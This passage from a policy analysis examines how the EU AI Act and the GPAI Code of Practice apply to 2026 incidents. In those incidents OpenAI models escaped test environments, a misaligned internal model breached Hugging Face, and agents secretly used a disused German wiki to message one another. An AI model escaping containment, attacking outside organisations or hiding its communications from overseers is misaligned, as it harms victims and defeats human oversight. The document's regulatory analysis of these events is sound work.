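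The officials gave no dates, so their account doesn't show whether OpenAI was on time. If the five days began on 16 July, a private notice at any time before OpenAI's announcement on the 21st would have met the deadline. But OpenAI may have known about the breach before Hugging Face disclosed it. The escapes in May would also have needed their own report if they counted as serious incidents.

In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) argues that the Hugging Face breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. The American laws appear narrower still. Arnold and Llerena point out that California and New York define four kinds of reportable incident, three of which require actual harm such as injury. The fourth covers a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. They conclude that OpenAI arguably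 had no duty to report the breach under either law.

In a second incident, OpenAI agents took over a disused German wiki in the spring and used it for two months to exchange messages, producing about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. Two days later the Commission said it had received an incident report but would not say when. The Next Web observes that the agents stole nothing and did no measurable harm, so neither of the code's deadlines clearly applied.

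That is a weakness in the wording, because a harmless escape can warn of a harmful one. The drafters could have required a report whenever a model leaves its test environment without permission, whatever it does next. Companies would have to report more trivial cases, but nobody would first need to decide whether the damage was serious enough.

### Is a model in testing covered?

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. This exemption is the main legal obstacle to action over the summer's incidents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the breach mainly to a research model that the company used only internally. If the Act does not cover such a model, the developer has no duty under it to assess the model's risks or report incidents.

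The code can't easily fill that gap. Officially it adds no obligations to those in the Act, so a company can argue that the code requires nothing beyond the Act.

This argument has several answers. The Commission told MLex that a developer's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Arguably, a test also stops being a laboratory test once the model is attacking a real company. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex that the Act should not leave a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent escapes.

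The facts may also help the Commission. One of the two models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which Stan describes as OpenAI's flagship. If Sol was already on the market, OpenAI had duties regarding it whatever the status of the other model. A provider must also notify the AI Office within two weeks when a model meets the criteria for systemic risk. Bristows expected this notification to be among the first steps for companies whose models were still in development, which suggests that some duties under the Act begin before a model's release.

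None of this is settled. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German MEP who helped negotiate the Act, said that case-by-case assessment was "not enough for legal certainty" and that the Act would need updating if the exemption proved that broad. If the exemption were so narrow that every internal experiment brought the full set of duties, companies might run fewer tests of dangerous abilities, or run them outside the EU's reach. Lawmakers could avoid much of this problem by applying only a few duties to internal models, such as containing them securely and promptly reporting escapes.

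### From requests to investigations

Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily after the incidents. The office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Commission's Henna Virkkunen said in October that the office was asking about security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether companies run models in environments the models can't break out of.

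On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that they could open in December or slip to January. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, despite the exemption. They also said the Commission wanted to know whether the breaches had affected organisations based in the EU. The Commission said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

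An investigation would probably have to address the research exemption first. If the Commission fined a company based on a narrow reading of the exemption, the company could challenge the fine in court, and a ruling might take years. The Commission could avoid that risk by accepting binding commitments from the company, for example to contain models more securely during tests. That would bring better safeguards sooner, but the scope of the law would stay unclear for every other developer.

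### Giving content to Commitment 8

The investigations concern events that the drafters could describe only in general terms. Other parts of the code are vague because they deal with how a company organises itself. Two companies could do very different things under Commitment 8, which requires them to define who is responsible for managing systemic risks, give those people "appropriate" resources and promote a healthy risk culture.

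In October 2026, more than a year after the first companies signed the code, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a study of what the commitment to allocate responsibility for risk means. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, which sets out four responsibilities. Roughly speaking, somebody at the top must supervise (oversight of risk), somebody must manage each risk (ownership of risk), others must help and keep watch (support and monitoring), and somebody must check that the arrangement works (assurance). A company must describe in its safety framework who does what.

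The study interprets the measure as a lawyer would interpret a statute, looking first at the ordinary meaning of the words, then at the surrounding text and related law, and then at the purpose. It also applies general principles of EU law, such as proportionality and the principle that a rule should have practical effect. It compares the result with good practice in other safety-critical industries and ends with priorities and a detailed checklist.

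If the text doesn't forbid it, a literal reading might let a developer make the same executive responsible for managing the risk that a model escapes and for checking that the company manages it well. A reading based on purpose would not allow this, because assurance means little when people check their own work. Signatories have already accepted that the safety chapter should be read for its purpose, so they would find it hard to object to this method.

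In May, somebody allowed an OpenAI evaluation to continue after models had escaped, which shows why clear responsibility for risk matters. Under Commitment 8, a company's framework should state who is responsible for that risk and who supervises them, and those people should have the information and resources to do their jobs.

The study offers a way around the problem that vague wording creates in negotiations. The drafters got companies to sign a general text. A more precise reading came later, when companies could no longer delay the code by objecting, and it gives auditors a checklist. But a company could fairly complain that it signed the commitment and not the checklist, and it may leave the code if such readings become too demanding. The checklist also has limited authority because its items are recommendations and do not change the code's text. It mostly covers a company's procedures,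 so a developer could follow every item and still let a model escape.

### The case for patience and the case for speed

Critics wanted the AI Office to act faster. In July, the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, said that Europe had met the Hugging Face incident with "silence", Soares reports. Before enforcement began, a group of researchers and campaigners urged the Commission in a letter to use its powers early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, thought that the first three to six months would "set the tone for years". She argued that because the office had so few staff, it should concentrate on the handful of companies with the most capable models.

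The carmakers' promise supports part of this view. Their progress slowed when the threatened law was years away, so companies may stop preparing for a law if the regulator waits too long. Political pressure could cause a similar delay. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". A developer may reasonably wonder whether the Commission will risk a similar response over AI.

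But the pace has not been unusually slow. The AI Office sent its first requests 22 days after it gained its powers. If it opens investigations in December or January, it will have taken four or five months. Christoph compares this with the Digital Services Act, under which the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the duties taking effect in August 2023. Those cases led to no fines in the first year, but he argues that platforms took their duties more seriously once they saw the Commission investigating. The platform team, however, had more staff and years of experience in competition cases.

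The AI Office also has a good reason to start cooperatively, because it depends heavily on what companies tell it. Suppose reporting an incident does a company 20 units of harm through extra questions and bad publicity, while hiding it does 100 if it comes out. If one hidden incident in ten comes out, hiding does 10 units of harm on average, and the company says nothing. If one in three comes out, the average rises to about 33, and the company reports the incident. A regulator can get more reports by being gentler with companies that come forward, or by finding more of the incidents they hide. The Commission has done a little of the first by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and the whistleblower channel may help with the second.

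Opening the first investigations against two companies that disclosed their own incidents could discourage others from disclosing theirs. The Commission could reduce that risk by fining companies less if they report within the deadline than if they wait until a victim or researcher makes the incident public. Short and Toffel's findings on self-policing also support combining a friendly tone with frequent checks, which would require more than 36 people.

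Four months are too few to tell whether the code has made AI safer, and the most obvious measure, the number of incidents companies report, could mislead. Suppose ten models escape in one year and companies report two of the escapes, then six escape the next year and companies report five. Reports have more than doubled, although escapes have fallen by 40%. The AI Office could learn more by using its Article 92 powers to run the same containment tests on each developer's successive models. The results wouldn't depend on what companies chose to report, though the Office would still need to work out how much of any improvement came from the code.
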